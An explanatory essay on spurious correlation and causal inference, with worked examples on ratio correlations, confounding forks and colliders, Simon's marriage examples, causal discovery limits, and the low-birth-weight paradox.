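# Spurious correlation and causal knowledge: why data alone cannot say which features are relevant

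## What a spurious correlation is and how causal graphs describe one

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two quantities that does not reflect the kind of connection someone wants to rely on. Two quantities correlate when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. The usual measure is a coefficient between −1 and +1, which is zero when the two have no straight-line relation. Counts of storks correlate with human birth rates, and a forecaster may predict births better by using the stork count. But Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that this gives politicians no reason to expect that increasing the number of storks would raise the birth rate. The stork and birth figures are observational data, which record what happened without anyone setting the variables on purpose. These records cannot show whether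 the correlation is spurious, because they don't include what causes what or how someone means to use the prediction.

### Ratios, mixtures and time series

The term began with a piece of arithmetic. In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson considered three measurements, X₁, X₂ and X₃, that have nothing to do with one another, and the two ratios X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃. The ratios correlate, because whenever X₃ happens to be large both of them shrink. The strength depends on the relative spread v of each measurement, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. For small spreads, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook by G. Udny Yule, derives

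r ≈ v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)).

The numerator is the variation that the ratios share, and the denominator combines all the variation in each. When the spreads are equal, the expression reduces to v²/2v², or 0.5. Yule illustrates this with a heap of human bones. If someone groups measurements of three different bones in threes at random, the ratios of two of them to the third will still correlate at about 0.5. An exercise in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives Pearson's spreads for real skulls (3.89 per cent for breadth, 3.50 for height, 3.24 for length). With these values, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length, even if every breadth, height and length came from a different skull.

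Pearson imagined an imp who shuffles the measurements in this way. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, did this with measurements of more than 1,100 men's heads, pairing each length with a breadth from another head. Length correlated with the index (breadth as a percentage of length) at −0.43 in the real data and −0.70 in the shuffled data. Long heads also tend to be broad, which partly offsets the effect of dividing by length in the real data, and shuffling removes that tendency.

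These correlations between ratios are real, and they help predict one skull index from another. But they mislead a biologist who takes them as evidence that breadth and height grow together, a relationship Pearson called organic correlation.

Pearson also used the word "spurious" for correlations that come from mixing groups. A lecture slide titled *Pearson's Shock* quotes him as saying that a mixture of several groups, "each of which exhibits in itself no organic correlation", will show some correlation. Suppose X and Y vary independently within each of two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second group averages two units higher on both. The pooled correlation coefficient is then 0.5, although X does not help predict Y within either group.

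A third use, under a slightly different name, appears in Yule (1926), *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, which compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation coefficient was 0.9512. By the ordinary test, which puts the standard error for 46 unrelated pairs at 0.147, chance could practically never produce such a figure. Yule imagined an enthusiast who credits both declines to the progress of science, but thought most people would agree that the correlation was sheer nonsense. Yule also rejected time itself as the explanation, writing "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor".

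Yule's explanation was that the test assumes each observation is independent of the one before, which is not true of successive years. To show the effect, Yule took two sine curves a quarter of a period apart, whose correlation over a whole period is zero. Over a short stretch each curve is nearly a straight line, so the most frequent coefficients are those close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true value of zero.

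Yule expected the marriage correlation to disappear in a much longer record. That would happen with sine curves but not with random walks, in which each value is the last one plus an independent random step. Across pairs of unrelated walks, the correlation coefficient keeps a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long the walks are, a figure that Zhu and Xie (2026) take from earlier work in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*. They prove that the problem persists for distance correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 whose true value is zero only when two quantities are independent. In their simulations of 2,000 pairs of walks with 5,000 points each, 82 per cent of the pairs had a distance correlation above 0.3, while the average for the individual steps was 0.025.

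Switching to ranks helps only a little. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, find limiting standard deviations of about 0.47 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.33 for Kendall's, the two common measures that use only the order of the values. With 2,000 observations, the conventional 5 per cent tests reject independence when these coefficients exceed 0.044 and 0.029 respectively, so they wrongly reject it for most pairs of independent walks.

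The vocabulary of spurious correlation already covered effects of arithmetic and pooling, and a failure of sampling theory. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. Herbert Simon added an explicitly causal definition in 1954, and machine learning researchers have since added several more.

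### Forks, chains and colliders

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes associational concepts from causal ones. A concept is associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, that is, from how often each combination of values occurs. Correlation, regression and conditional independence are associational, while Pearl classes spurious correlation as causal, along with influence, effect and confounding. A larger sample only gives a more exact estimate of the joint distribution, so judging a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense requires some assumption about causes. More data usually reduce the influence of a statistician's prior guesses about a parameter, but they don't reduce the influence of a causal assumption in this way.

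Causal graphs record these assumptions. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no cycles. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which the data may show to be small. Most reasoning about causal graphs uses three small shapes.

In a fork, X ← Z → Y, a common cause (or confounder) Z makes X and Y correlate. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for this example. The food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food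 and 0.1 otherwise, which makes 0.17 overall. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 0.17², or about 2.9 per cent, of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. On nights with tainted food, both are ill 64 per cent of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. On the other nights, both are ill 1 per cent of the time, which is 0.1 × 0.1. So once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

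In a chain, X → Z → Y, the middle variable Z is a mediator, which carries the effect of X to Y. For example, rain wets the road, and a wet road makes cars skid. If rain affects skidding only by wetting the road, then rain and skidding correlate across all days, but among equally wet roads, cars are just as likely to skid whether the water came from rain or a burst pipe.

A collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves the opposite way. Its two causes are independent until someone holds the effect fixed. Pearl's example is two independent coin tosses and a truthful report that at least one came up tails. Given the report, the tosses are correlated, even though neither affects the other. If the first coin is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails.

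For larger graphs Pearl combines these shapes into a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is any unbroken run of arrows, whichever way the arrows point. It carries correlation unless something blocks it, and there are two ways for that to happen:

- The path contains a fork or chain variable that the analyst holds fixed.
- The path contains a collider, and the analyst has fixed neither the collider nor anything it causes, directly or through other variables.

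If every path between X and Y is blocked, they are independent. If a path is open, they are normally correlated, although two open paths can in principle cancel exactly. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that this does not happen, an assumption called faithfulness. "Holding a variable fixed" here means comparing only cases that share its value, which requires no intervention.

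Two of the older meanings fit this scheme. Pearson's mixed groups are a fork with group membership at the top. The ratios are also a fork, with X₃ at the top, if an arithmetical definition counts as an arrow. Yule's marriages and deaths do not fit, because he argued that no path joins them.

The rule also shows why data alone cannot always determine the causal graph. In a fork, a chain, or a chain with both arrows reversed, the outer variables correlate but stop correlating once the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. Of the shapes with one variable in the middle, only the collider produces a different pattern.

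### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Causal graphs that fit the same observational data equally well can still imply different results for an intervention. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the graph, this means removing every arrow into X and keeping the rest. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case.

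The theatre company shows the difference between observing an illness and causing one. On nights when the leading man is ill, the leading lady is ill with probability 0.073/0.17, or about 0.43. If a rival instead doses the leading man with something that makes him ill every night, her probability of illness is 0.17, her usual rate.

When a graph has no hidden common causes, Pearl's general method writes the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For food T and the two illnesses L (hers) and M (his), this is P(T) P(L | T) P(M | T). The method represents making him ill, do(M = ill), by removing the factor for M. Her risk is then its average over all nights, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Observing that he is ill instead raises the probability of tainted food from 0.10 to 0.47, which also raises her risk.

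Sometimes the probability under intervention equals the observed one. Tainting the food on purpose would make the leading lady ill with probability 0.8, the same as on nights when the food is bad anyway, because nothing in the graph causes both the bad food and her illness. Ordinary records are then enough to predict the result of the intervention, but it is the graph that justifies using them this way, and the graph came from knowledge about restaurants.

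### Where a correlation can come from

Reichenbach turned the theatre example into a general principle, published posthumously in 1956. It says that if two events correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they become independent once we account for that cause. The principle justifies inferring some causal connection from a correlation, even when we don't know which one.

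Elliott Sober raised the standard objection. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reproduces Sober's illustrative table of eight years, for which the correlation coefficient is 0.99. Both quantities are above their averages in the same four years. Sober sees no common cause and attributes the two rises to separate local conditions.

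Defenders of the principle disagree about whether the correlation is real. Kevin Hoover argues that the table shows an association in a sample but not a correlation in the underlying probabilities, because successive years are not repeated draws from one stable distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much the same reply but notes a problem with it. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so a strict reading of this requirement might also exclude the theatre company. Daniel Steel accepts the correlation as real and explains it by Pearson's pooling effect, since the data mix periods with different averages.

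According to a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues, one can always enlarge a probability model to include an event with the statistical profile of a common cause. San Pedro considers it a fair but answerable worry that the added event may often have no physical meaning. If the theorem is right, data alone could not refute Reichenbach's principle. Sober's case rests instead on a common cause being "not very plausible, given the rest of what we believe", which is causal knowledge from outside the data.

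Hoover's reply seems the most useful in practice, and it agrees with the results on random walks. Separate patients or photographs are much closer to independent draws than successive years are, so a strong correlation in a large sample of them needs a causal explanation. One possible explanation is selection, because including only some cases in a data set can condition on a collider before the analysis begins.

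| Source of the correlation | Graph | Example (X and Y) | Does setting X change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X → Y | Wet road and skidding | Yes |
| Y causes X | X ← Y | Symptom and disease | No |
| Common cause | X ← Z → Y | Barometer reading and storm | No |
| Selection | X → Z ← Y, with Z held fixed | Two coins, at least one tails | No |
| Chance or shared trend | No open path | Church marriages and death rate | No |

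Several of these can operate at once in one data set. The first four support prediction as long as new cases arise in the same way as the old ones, but the last does so only while the trend or coincidence lasts.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

A predictor estimates a label from features, which are properties of the input. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish two directions of prediction. Causal prediction goes from causes to their effect, as when a biologist uses a DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice a gene's transcript. Anticausal prediction goes from an effect back to its cause, and their example is reading handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that names the digit is inferring the intention from the image.

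The direction matters under the assumption that the process turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how common each value of the cause is. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. In causal prediction, a new mix of inputs therefore leaves P(label | features) unchanged. For example, the splicing machinery may work similarly in two species whose genomes differ considerably.

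In anticausal prediction, P(features | label) is stable, but P(label | features) changes whenever the labels become more or less common. Suppose a crooked stroke appears in 20 per cent of handwritten 7s and 5 per cent of 1s. If the two digits are equally common, a digit with the stroke is a 7 with probability 0.8. If 1s are four times as common as 7s, that probability falls to 0.5, even though everyone's handwriting is unchanged. A program that had learned the 0.8 figure would be overconfident where 1s are more common. Someone who knew that the digit causes the stroke, and knew the new frequencies, could correct the program's estimate with Bayes' rule.

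Schölkopf and colleagues consider one cause, one effect and no hidden common cause, but real data sets are rarely that simple. Even the digit example can be described by a different graph. If the writer chooses a digit, draws it and then notes down the label, the intention causes both the image and the label, and changing the label would not alter the drawing. This makes no difference to a program that sorts envelopes, but it would matter to someone who hoped to change what people write by changing the labels. For each of the eight cases, we therefore need to ask which graph produced the correlation and what the predictor is for.

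## Marriage, sweets and absence from work: the same correlations from different causes

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper on spurious correlation takes two examples from Hans Zeisel's handbook *Say It with Figures*. In the first, groups of people with a larger share of married members ate less candy per head. Older groups had more married members and ate less candy, and among groups of the same average age the correlation between marriage and candy nearly disappeared. In the second, groups of women in paid work had more absences if more of the women were married, but the correlation was virtually zero among groups that did the same hours of housework.

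Simon concluded that the correlation between marriage and sweets was spurious, because people both marry and lose their taste for sweets as they get older. But he thought the correlation between marriage and absence was genuine, because marriage brought more housework, which kept women away from work. It bothered Simon that the same statistical evidence had led to opposite conclusions. They differed because we know from common sense that marrying doesn't make anyone older but could easily add to the housework.

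### The arithmetic of a fork and a chain

The problem is easiest to see with standardised variables, which all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let X be marriage, Y the outcome, and Z the third variable (age or housework). The sweets example is a fork, X ← Z → Y, and the absence example is a chain, X → Z → Y. Suppose the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.5 in both:

- Fork: X = 0.8Z + noise, and Y = 0.5Z + noise.
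- Chain: Z = 0.8X + noise, and Y = 0.5Z + noise.

The noise terms are independent of one another and of the causes in their own equations. In both cases X and Z correlate at 0.8, Z and Y at 0.5, and X and Y at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. (To match the sweets example, one coefficient would be negative, which only changes signs.) The partial correlation, which measures how X and Y correlate once Z is held fixed, is

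r(XY·Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)) / √((1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)).

The numerator is 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0 for both graphs. The reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y, gives the same figures. The three graphs differ only in what happens when someone intervenes.

| Graph | r(XY) | r(XY·Z) | Change in Y if X is raised by 1 | Change in X if Z is raised by 1 | Change in Y if Z is raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
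| X ← Z → Y | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X → Z → Y | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the noise is normally distributed, the correlations determine the joint distribution. The three graphs then produce data with the same distribution, so no statistic could tell them apart, however large the sample. An experiment on Z would distinguish all three, as the last two columns show.

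### What Simon's wider system has to assume

Simon's remedy was to put the two variables, X and Y, in a larger system of equations, with enough assumptions to determine its coefficients. If X influences Y in that system, the correlation is genuine.

In the most general linear system of three variables, each variable depends on the other two and on an error term, so there are six coefficients. The observed correlations alone cannot determine all six. Assuming that the three error terms are uncorrelated gives three equations, so three more assumptions are needed. A causal order provides them by setting to zero the three coefficients for the effects of later variables on earlier ones.

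With the order age, marriage, sweets, arrows can run from age to marriage, from age to sweets and from marriage to sweets. The correlations above give these arrows coefficients of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so marriage has no effect on sweets. With the order marriage, housework, absence, the coefficients are 0.8 from marriage to housework, 0.5 from housework to absence and 0 from marriage directly to absence. Marriage now affects absence by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 through housework. Once the analyst has chosen an order, the data determine all three coefficients, and both orders fit the data perfectly.

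The causal order assumed for age and marriage is safer than the one assumed for marriage and housework. Marriage cannot change anyone's age, but whether housework results from marriage is an empirical question about the households of the time. The assumption about the errors is also causal, because it rules out unmeasured common causes. Suppose local custom led women in some places both to marry more and to do more housework, whether or not they were married. The graph would then be X ← custom → Z → Y. The partial correlation would still be zero, but marriage would have no effect on absence, so the correlation Simon called "genuine" would be spurious.

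Imperfect measurement can also make marriage seem to have a small effect on sweets. If recorded age correlated with true age at only 0.9, the partial correlation in the fork would be about 0.12 instead of 0. *Barren proxies* (2013), a short post on a statistics blog, suggests that imperfect measurement is nearly universal, because almost every recorded variable is a stand-in for the actual cause. Its example is air pollution, where researchers have measured concentrations rather than the dose people received.

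### Which arrows the data can settle

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The fork and the two chains are equivalent. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow.

With three variables there are 25 possible graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The graph with no arrows and the three colliders each have a class to themselves. Every other class contains two or more graphs that differ in the direction of at least one arrow. All six graphs that join every pair of variables are equivalent. So if every pair is correlated, and stays correlated when the third variable is held fixed, the pattern of independences doesn't determine the direction of any arrow.

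With two variables the data are even less informative. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that three explanations can produce the same observational distributions. Chocolate may help scientists, prizes may lead people to eat chocolate, or, as common sense suggests, a common cause such as national wealth may produce both.

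Observational data help most with colliders. Suppose X and Y are independent and each contributes 0.6 to Z. Their correlation is then 0, but their partial correlation given Z is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. Neither the fork nor the chains can produce this pattern, so an analyst who finds it can draw both arrows into Z, provided there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds.

The inference here depends on faithfulness, the assumption that open paths don't cancel exactly. Suppose the chain from before had an extra arrow, by which X directly lowers Y by 0.40. The direct and indirect effects would cancel, leaving X and Y uncorrelated, although both would correlate with Z. With Z held fixed, X and Y would have a partial correlation of about −0.24. The analyst would see the pattern of a collider and conclude that Y causes Z, when in fact Z causes Y.

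The usual defence is that such a cancellation requires a coincidence. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that, for any graph, almost all the distributions it allows are faithful. The exceptions have measure zero, just as a line has no area. This defence is weaker for finite samples. With 400 records, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.05, so a direct effect between −0.3 and −0.5 would usually leave a correlation too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Some systems also cancel effects by design. A good thermostat makes the heating burn more fuel on cold days, so the indoor temperature hardly varies with the weather.

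Hidden common causes weaken these conclusions further, but some survive. If X and Y are independent and both correlate with Z, X might correlate with Z because a hidden factor causes both, rather than because X causes Z. The analyst can still conclude that Z does not cause X or Y. With a fourth variable, the analyst can sometimes establish a causal effect. Suppose rain and burst pipes are independent, each is associated with wet roads, and each is associated with skidding only through wet roads. If skidding made roads wet, or a hidden factor caused both wet roads and skidding, then rain and skidding would be independent over all days. They are associated, so wet roads must cause skidding. This argument needs no experiment and holds even if there are hidden causes, but it assumes faithfulness and no causal cycles.

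### Why no statistical test detects confounding

The effect of X on Y is confounded when P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y | do(X = x)), usually because X and Y share a cause. Many researchers would like to test for confounding using the data alone. According to Pearl, many of them still accept a definition under which, roughly, U is a potential confounder if it is associated with both X and Y. He argues that this definition and all its variants must fail, because if they worked, an analyst could find the confounders in observational data, adjust for them and obtain a causal effect without any causal assumptions.

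A reader who doubts that causal conclusions always need causal assumptions could find this argument circular. Simon's examples prove the point more directly. The fork is confounded and the chain is not, yet with normal noise they produce identical data. Any test for confounding that used only the data would therefore give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

Specific tests for confounding can give false alarms and can also miss real confounding. A mediator such as housework is associated with both marriage and absence, so it meets the definition of a confounder without confounding anything. Considering only variables that X does not affect would exclude mediators, but that is already a causal condition, and false alarms remain. Suppose an unmeasured variable A affects both Z and X, another unmeasured variable B affects both Z and Y, and all four coefficients are 0.6. Z then correlates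 with X and with Y at 0.36, although nothing confounds the effect of X on Y. Pearl calls such a Z a barren proxy because it influences neither X nor Y and only reflects variables that do. If X has no effect on Y, adjusting for Z produces a partial correlation of about −0.15 instead of zero. A false alarm also occurs when two confounders bias the estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions, so that the total bias is zero.

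A test can also miss real confounding. Suppose X happens when two fair coin tosses match, and Y happens when they differ. X and Y never happen together, although neither affects the other. But each coin on its own is independent of both X and Y, so an analyst who checks the coins one at a time finds no confounder. The confounder may also be a variable that nobody recorded.

Some analysts instead check whether an estimate changes when they hold another variable fixed. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, stress that such a change, called noncollapsibility, is different from confounding. The odds ratio, a common measure in medicine, can change in this way even when randomisation has ruled out confounding. In a randomised trial with two equally large groups of patients, treatment might raise the chance of recovery from 50 to 80 per cent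 in one group and from 20 to 50 per cent in the other. Treatment then multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 in each group, but by only about 3.4 in the pooled data, where recovery rises from 35 to 65 per cent.

Pearl nevertheless considers the associational tests almost right. He calls a comparison stably unconfounded if it would stay unbiased whatever the strengths of the arrows in the graph. Suppose an analyst knows that X does not affect Z and that Z may affect Y. If Z is associated with X, and also with Y among cases with the same X, then the comparison cannot be stably unconfounded. It could still be unbiased, but only by the kind of coincidence that the faithfulness assumption rules out.

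Age meets these requirements in the sweets example because marriage cannot affect it, it may well affect appetite, and it has both associations. Housework does not, because marriage may affect it. A little causal knowledge about one variable therefore turns an invalid test into a useful warning of confounding, but a comparison that triggers no warning may still be confounded by something else. To choose which variables to hold fixed, an analyst needs a fuller graph and a rule such as the back-door criterion, which *The Mathematics of Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, 2007) sets out.

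### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that Simon's pair of examples is typical. Their theorem concerns three layers of questions. The first is about what people observe, such as how often married employees are absent. The second is about interventions, such as how often employees would be absent if someone made them marry. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether a particular married employee who stayed at home on Monday would have come to work had she been single.

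According to the theorem, for almost all causal models, the complete answers at one layer do not determine the complete answers at the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines a layer as "collapsing" to a lower one, for a given model, if every other model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The set of models for which this happens has measure zero. The result is stronger for the step from observation to intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that complete observational facts never determine all the interventional ones.

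In the theatre company, the leading man is ill on 17 per cent of nights, and he and the leading lady are both ill on 7.3 per cent. If a rival made him ill every night, nothing would change on the nights when he was going to be ill anyway, so she would be ill on at least 7.3 per cent of nights. Without a causal graph, we can't tell how often she would be ill on the other 83 per cent, so her overall rate could be anywhere from 7.3 to 90.3 per cent. The graph, which assumes that the actors share only their food, narrows this to 17 per cent.

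Experiments, similarly, cannot always answer counterfactual questions, which form the third layer. Suppose that half of the patients in a large randomised trial recover, whether or not they take the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, says that counterfactual questions can be answered only with a model of the underlying mechanisms, or at least some of its properties. There are exceptions, such as fully deterministic models. If everyone recovered with the drug and nobody did without it, we would know what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

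The theorem covers the set of all causal models, but researchers normally work with a much smaller set, so causal inference from observational data can still be possible. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* distinguishes two ways of justifying the smaller set. Researchers may rely on expert knowledge, as when they assume that marriage doesn't affect age, or they may argue that an assumption, such as faithfulness, excludes only a negligible part of the possibilities. Expert knowledge seems the more reliable justification, because a set of excluded models can have measure zero and still include ordinary systems such as thermostats.

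### How far causal discovery can go

Researchers in causal discovery try to infer causal graphs from data. The classic approach starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any pair that becomes independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. Next it orients the colliders, and then any remaining links whose reverse direction would create a new collider or a cycle. The result is an equivalence class of graphs, with some links left undirected. Orienting more of them requires further assumptions.

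Time order is the simplest kind of causal knowledge. If Z is determined before X, then X cannot cause Z, which rules out the chain X → Z → Y. For example, a person's wedding cannot cause their year of birth. A complete time order fixes the direction of every arrow, but it doesn't rule out hidden common causes.

Assumptions about noise can reveal the direction of causation even when there are only two variables. If X is the roll of a die and Y is the sum of X and a second roll, then Y minus X is the second roll, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6 whatever X was. In the reverse direction, the best straight-line prediction of X is half of Y. When Y is 12, X must be 6, so the prediction is exact, but when Y is 7, the prediction can be off by as much as 2.5 in either direction. The size of the error depends on Y, so the backward model does not have independent noise. An analyst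 who assumes that the true model is linear, with independent noise and no hidden common cause, can therefore conclude that X causes Y.

This works only if the noise is not normal, because normal noise makes the error independent in both directions. With suitable non-normal noise, the same reasoning would separate the fork and chains in the table above. Additive-noise methods extend the idea to curved relationships. They assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, and except in special cases only one direction fits. These methods do get causal direction from observational data, but they depend on that assumption about how causes produce effects. If the noise is multiplied rather than added, the method may find that neither direction fits, or it may pick the wrong one.

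Their record on real data is modest. In 2016, Joris Mooij and colleagues published a benchmark of about 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. An additive-noise method, among the best they tried, was right for 63 per cent of pairs, plus or minus 10 points, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Results on simulated data often look much better, but in 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues found that this can be a product of how the data are simulated. In typical simulations each variable is calculated from its causes with noise added, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. Sorting the variables by variance did about as well as some prominent algorithms, and those algorithms became much less accurate once the variables were standardised. Their success had depended on differences in variance, which tend to follow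 the causal order in simulations but can change with the unit of measurement, for instance from metres to centimetres.

Another approach is to ask a language model for the common sense that Simon had to supply himself. *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (2024) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, judge whether pairs of variables are independent, polling it about 20 times for each pair. GPT-4 judged the divorce rate in Maine and margarine consumption to be independent in 19 of 20 votes, and the age of Miss America and murders by steam or hot objects to be independent in every vote. But 16 of 20 votes linked American chicken consumption to crude oil imports, on the grounds that the price of oil affects feed and transport costs. That explanation is reasonable, whether or not it accounts for the figures. The test is also easy, since these coincidences are famous and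 GPT-4's training data may have included them as examples of nonsense. Still, GPT-4 reached its verdicts from prior knowledge, without using the numbers in each series.

### Two bars and an experiment

Experiments can answer causal questions that observation alone cannot. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, construct an example with black-and-white images and a behaviour T, which could be a person's response or the firing of a neuron. Two hidden fair coins determine each image. If coin H₁ comes up heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if H₂ does, it contains a horizontal bar. Both the horizontal bar and heads on H₁ make T more likely. The vertical bar is correlated with T only because H₁ affects both.

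Suppose, for example, that T occurs with probability 0.1 when H₁ is tails and there is no horizontal bar, 0.5 when H₁ is heads or there is a horizontal bar but not both, and 0.9 when both are true. Among untouched images, T then follows 70 per cent of those with a vertical bar and 30 per cent of those without. The percentages are the same for the horizontal bar.

An experimenter can edit the images without changing the coins. T then occurs 70 per cent of the time when the experimenter draws a horizontal bar and 30 per cent of the time when they erase it. Drawing or erasing a vertical bar does not change how often T occurs. Both bars are still useful for predicting T from unedited images, since seeing the two together raises its probability to 0.9, but someone who wants to produce T should draw horizontal bars.

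There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 100 black or white pixels, far too many to test each one. Chalupka and colleagues group images into observational classes, within which P(T | image) is the same, and into causal classes, within which the probability of T is the same when an experimenter shows the image. They prove that, for almost all models, each observational class lies entirely within one causal class. One experiment per observational class is then enough, apart from sampling error, because the result applies to every other image in the class.

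The bars also provide an exception to that "almost all". With the probabilities above, an image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar both give T a probability of 0.5, so they belong to the same observational class. But if an experimenter showed them, one would produce T 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The theorem fails in this model whenever the two bars are exactly equally correlated with T. It holds if the probabilities differ even slightly, such as 0.50 and 0.52, but the analyst then needs enough data to detect that there are two classes.

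In a simulation based on the bars, the researchers trained a small neural network on the causal labels and used it to edit images, changing as little as possible to switch the behaviour on or off. At first, nearly 40 per cent of the edits failed. The researchers then checked the edited images against the true behaviour, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, 6 per cent of the edits failed. The program had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones.

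The experiment also makes causal assumptions, namely that the behaviour comes after the image and that editing the image doesn't affect the hidden coins. These are easier to defend than an assumption that no hidden common cause exists, because the experimenter controls the editing. The answer also depends on which behaviour is being studied. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, as Chalupka and colleagues remark, but seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

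Handwritten digits are a similar case. Schölkopf and colleagues described digit recognition as anticausal because they took the label to be the digit the writer intended, which causes the image. Chalupka and colleagues instead asked online workers whether an image contained a 7, so the image caused the label. They regard standard image collections as experimental data because people assigned the labels after looking at the pictures. The same picture of a 7, with the same label, can therefore belong to either causal graph, depending on whether the label came from the person who wrote the digit or from someone who read it.

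## Smoking, birth weight and infant death: when adjusting for a variable misleads

The usual advice for exposing a spurious correlation is to hold other variables fixed and see whether the correlation disappears, as Simon did with age. But holding a variable fixed can also create or reverse a correlation. Whether it helps depends on the causal graph, and records of births and infant deaths show that it can badly mislead.

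### Why small babies of smokers die less often

Women who smoke during pregnancy have smaller babies, and more of their babies die. But decades ago the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found that among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers were less likely to die. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reverses above about 3,000 grams.

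In 2006 Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues examined this pattern in American records for 1991 that link infant deaths to birth certificates. Infants of smokers died at 1.55 times the rate of other infants. Among infants under 2,500 grams, those of smokers died at 0.79 times the rate of the others.

De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Social disadvantage and infant mortality*, reproduce the causal graphs that the 2006 study compared. If smoking harmed babies only by reducing their weight, it would make no difference among babies of the same weight, so the ratio for them would be 1. If it harmed them only in ways unrelated to weight, the ratio would be the same whether or not weight was held fixed. Neither graph fits the data. A graph in which smoking affects babies both through their weight and in other ways does fit, but it would fit any data, and it would mean that smoking somehow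 protects small babies.

The study's preferred graph adds an unrecorded cause of both low weight and death, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Low weight is then a collider on the path smoking → low weight ← defect → death. Comparing babies of the same weight opens this path, which is otherwise blocked. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, quote an intuitive explanation by Tyler VanderWeele. If a small baby's mother smokes, smoking is probably the reason the baby is small, but if she doesn't, there must be some other reason, which may be much more dangerous.

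An invented example shows that adjusting for birth weight can reverse even a large effect. Suppose that smokers and non-smokers each have 102,000 babies, and that 2,000 babies in each group have a serious defect. Half of the babies with a defect are small, whether or not the mother smokes. Of the babies without a defect, 5 per cent of non-smokers' babies and 12 per cent of smokers' babies are small. For non-smokers' babies, the risk of death is 20 per cent with a defect and 0.4 per cent without one. Smoking multiplies both risks by 1.5, and weight itself has no effect on survival.

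| Babies | Deaths, non-smokers | Deaths, smokers | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 of 102,000 | 1,200 of 102,000 | 1.50 |
| Normal weight | 580 of 96,000 | 828 of 89,000 | 1.54 |
| Small | 220 of 6,000 | 372 of 13,000 | 0.78 |
| Small, with a defect | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Small, without a defect | 20 of 5,000 | 72 of 12,000 | 1.50 |

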